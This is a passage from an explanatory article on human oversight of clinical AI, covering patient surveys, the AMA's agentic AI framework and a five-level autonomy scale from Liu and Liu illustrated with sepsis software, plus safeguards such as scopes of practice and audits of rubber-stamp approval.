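Accountability is harder to automate. When a decision goes wrong, a patient can ask a named doctor to explain it, and professional bodies can discipline that doctor. Critics answer that signing off on a decision doesn't give a doctor real control over it, and Abulibdeh and colleagues would move liability to the organisations that design and deploy the AI. A hospital can pay compensation and explain its procedures, though a patient may still want to talk to someone who considered their case.

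In a survey by the World Endoscopy Organization, 92.3% of patients considered it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee the AI. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll finding that providers underestimate how willing patients are to let AI decide on their treatment, and that this willingness depends largely on human oversight. These results show that patients want review, but not that it protects them. If patients accept AI because they believe a doctor will study their case, a 30-second sign-off takes advantage of their trust.

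The American Medical Association insists that physicians stay in the loop, but it now also discusses when AI might act with more authority. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reports on the association's October framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The dispute is therefore partly about how much evidence an AI needs before a hospital stops asking a person to approve each action.

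### Where case-by-case approval ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, November 2026) offers a five-level scale of clinical autonomy for locating that point. The levels are illustrated here with software for suspected sepsis.

| Level | What the AI does | Sepsis example | Approval of each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Presents information | Shows the trend in a patient's temperature | The clinician decides and acts |
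| A1: advisory support | Recommends | Suggests a blood test | The clinician decides and writes the order |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that is ready to carry out | Fills in the order for the test | A clinician must approve before release |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits | Orders the test itself | None at the time |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manages care and adapts as it goes | Changes tests and monitoring over several days | None at the time |

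Level A2 requires case-by-case approval, but A3 does not. Liu and Liu classify each combination of task and action within its actual workflow, so one product can have several levels. The same software might order a blood test by itself (A3) but need a doctor's approval for antibiotics (A2). Classifying products this way is more useful than asking whether they have "a human in the loop", because a hospital can let software take cheap, reversible actions by itself and still require approval for dangerous ones.

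The scale also helps identify approval that exists only on paper. A sepsis alarm that orders a test before the nurse can respond is at A3, even if hospital policy calls the nurse its reviewer. At A2, Liu and Liu require authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so a doctor who signs 50 decisions in ten seconds does not meet the requirement. Genuine approval needs the conditions listed in Duke Health's *Comment*: knowledge of the system, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene.

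Beyond A2, the hospital needs other safeguards. Liu and Liu propose a written scope of practice for the AI, like the one that limits what a nurse or junior doctor may do, and a safety case that links each permission to evidence from the place where the AI will be used. If the conditions that support a permission no longer hold, the hospital withholds the action, moves the AI to a lower level of autonomy or suspends it. They regard greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks.

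The scale is a proposal, and researchers still have to test whether different hospitals would classify the same system alike. A vendor would gain from having its product placed at A2, where a clinician's approval makes the action look safer and may shift some of the blame to the clinician. A hospital can check that label against its own audit. If reviewers approve nearly everything within seconds and catch few of the errors, the AI is in effect working at A3 and needs the limits, monitoring and evidence required at that level.
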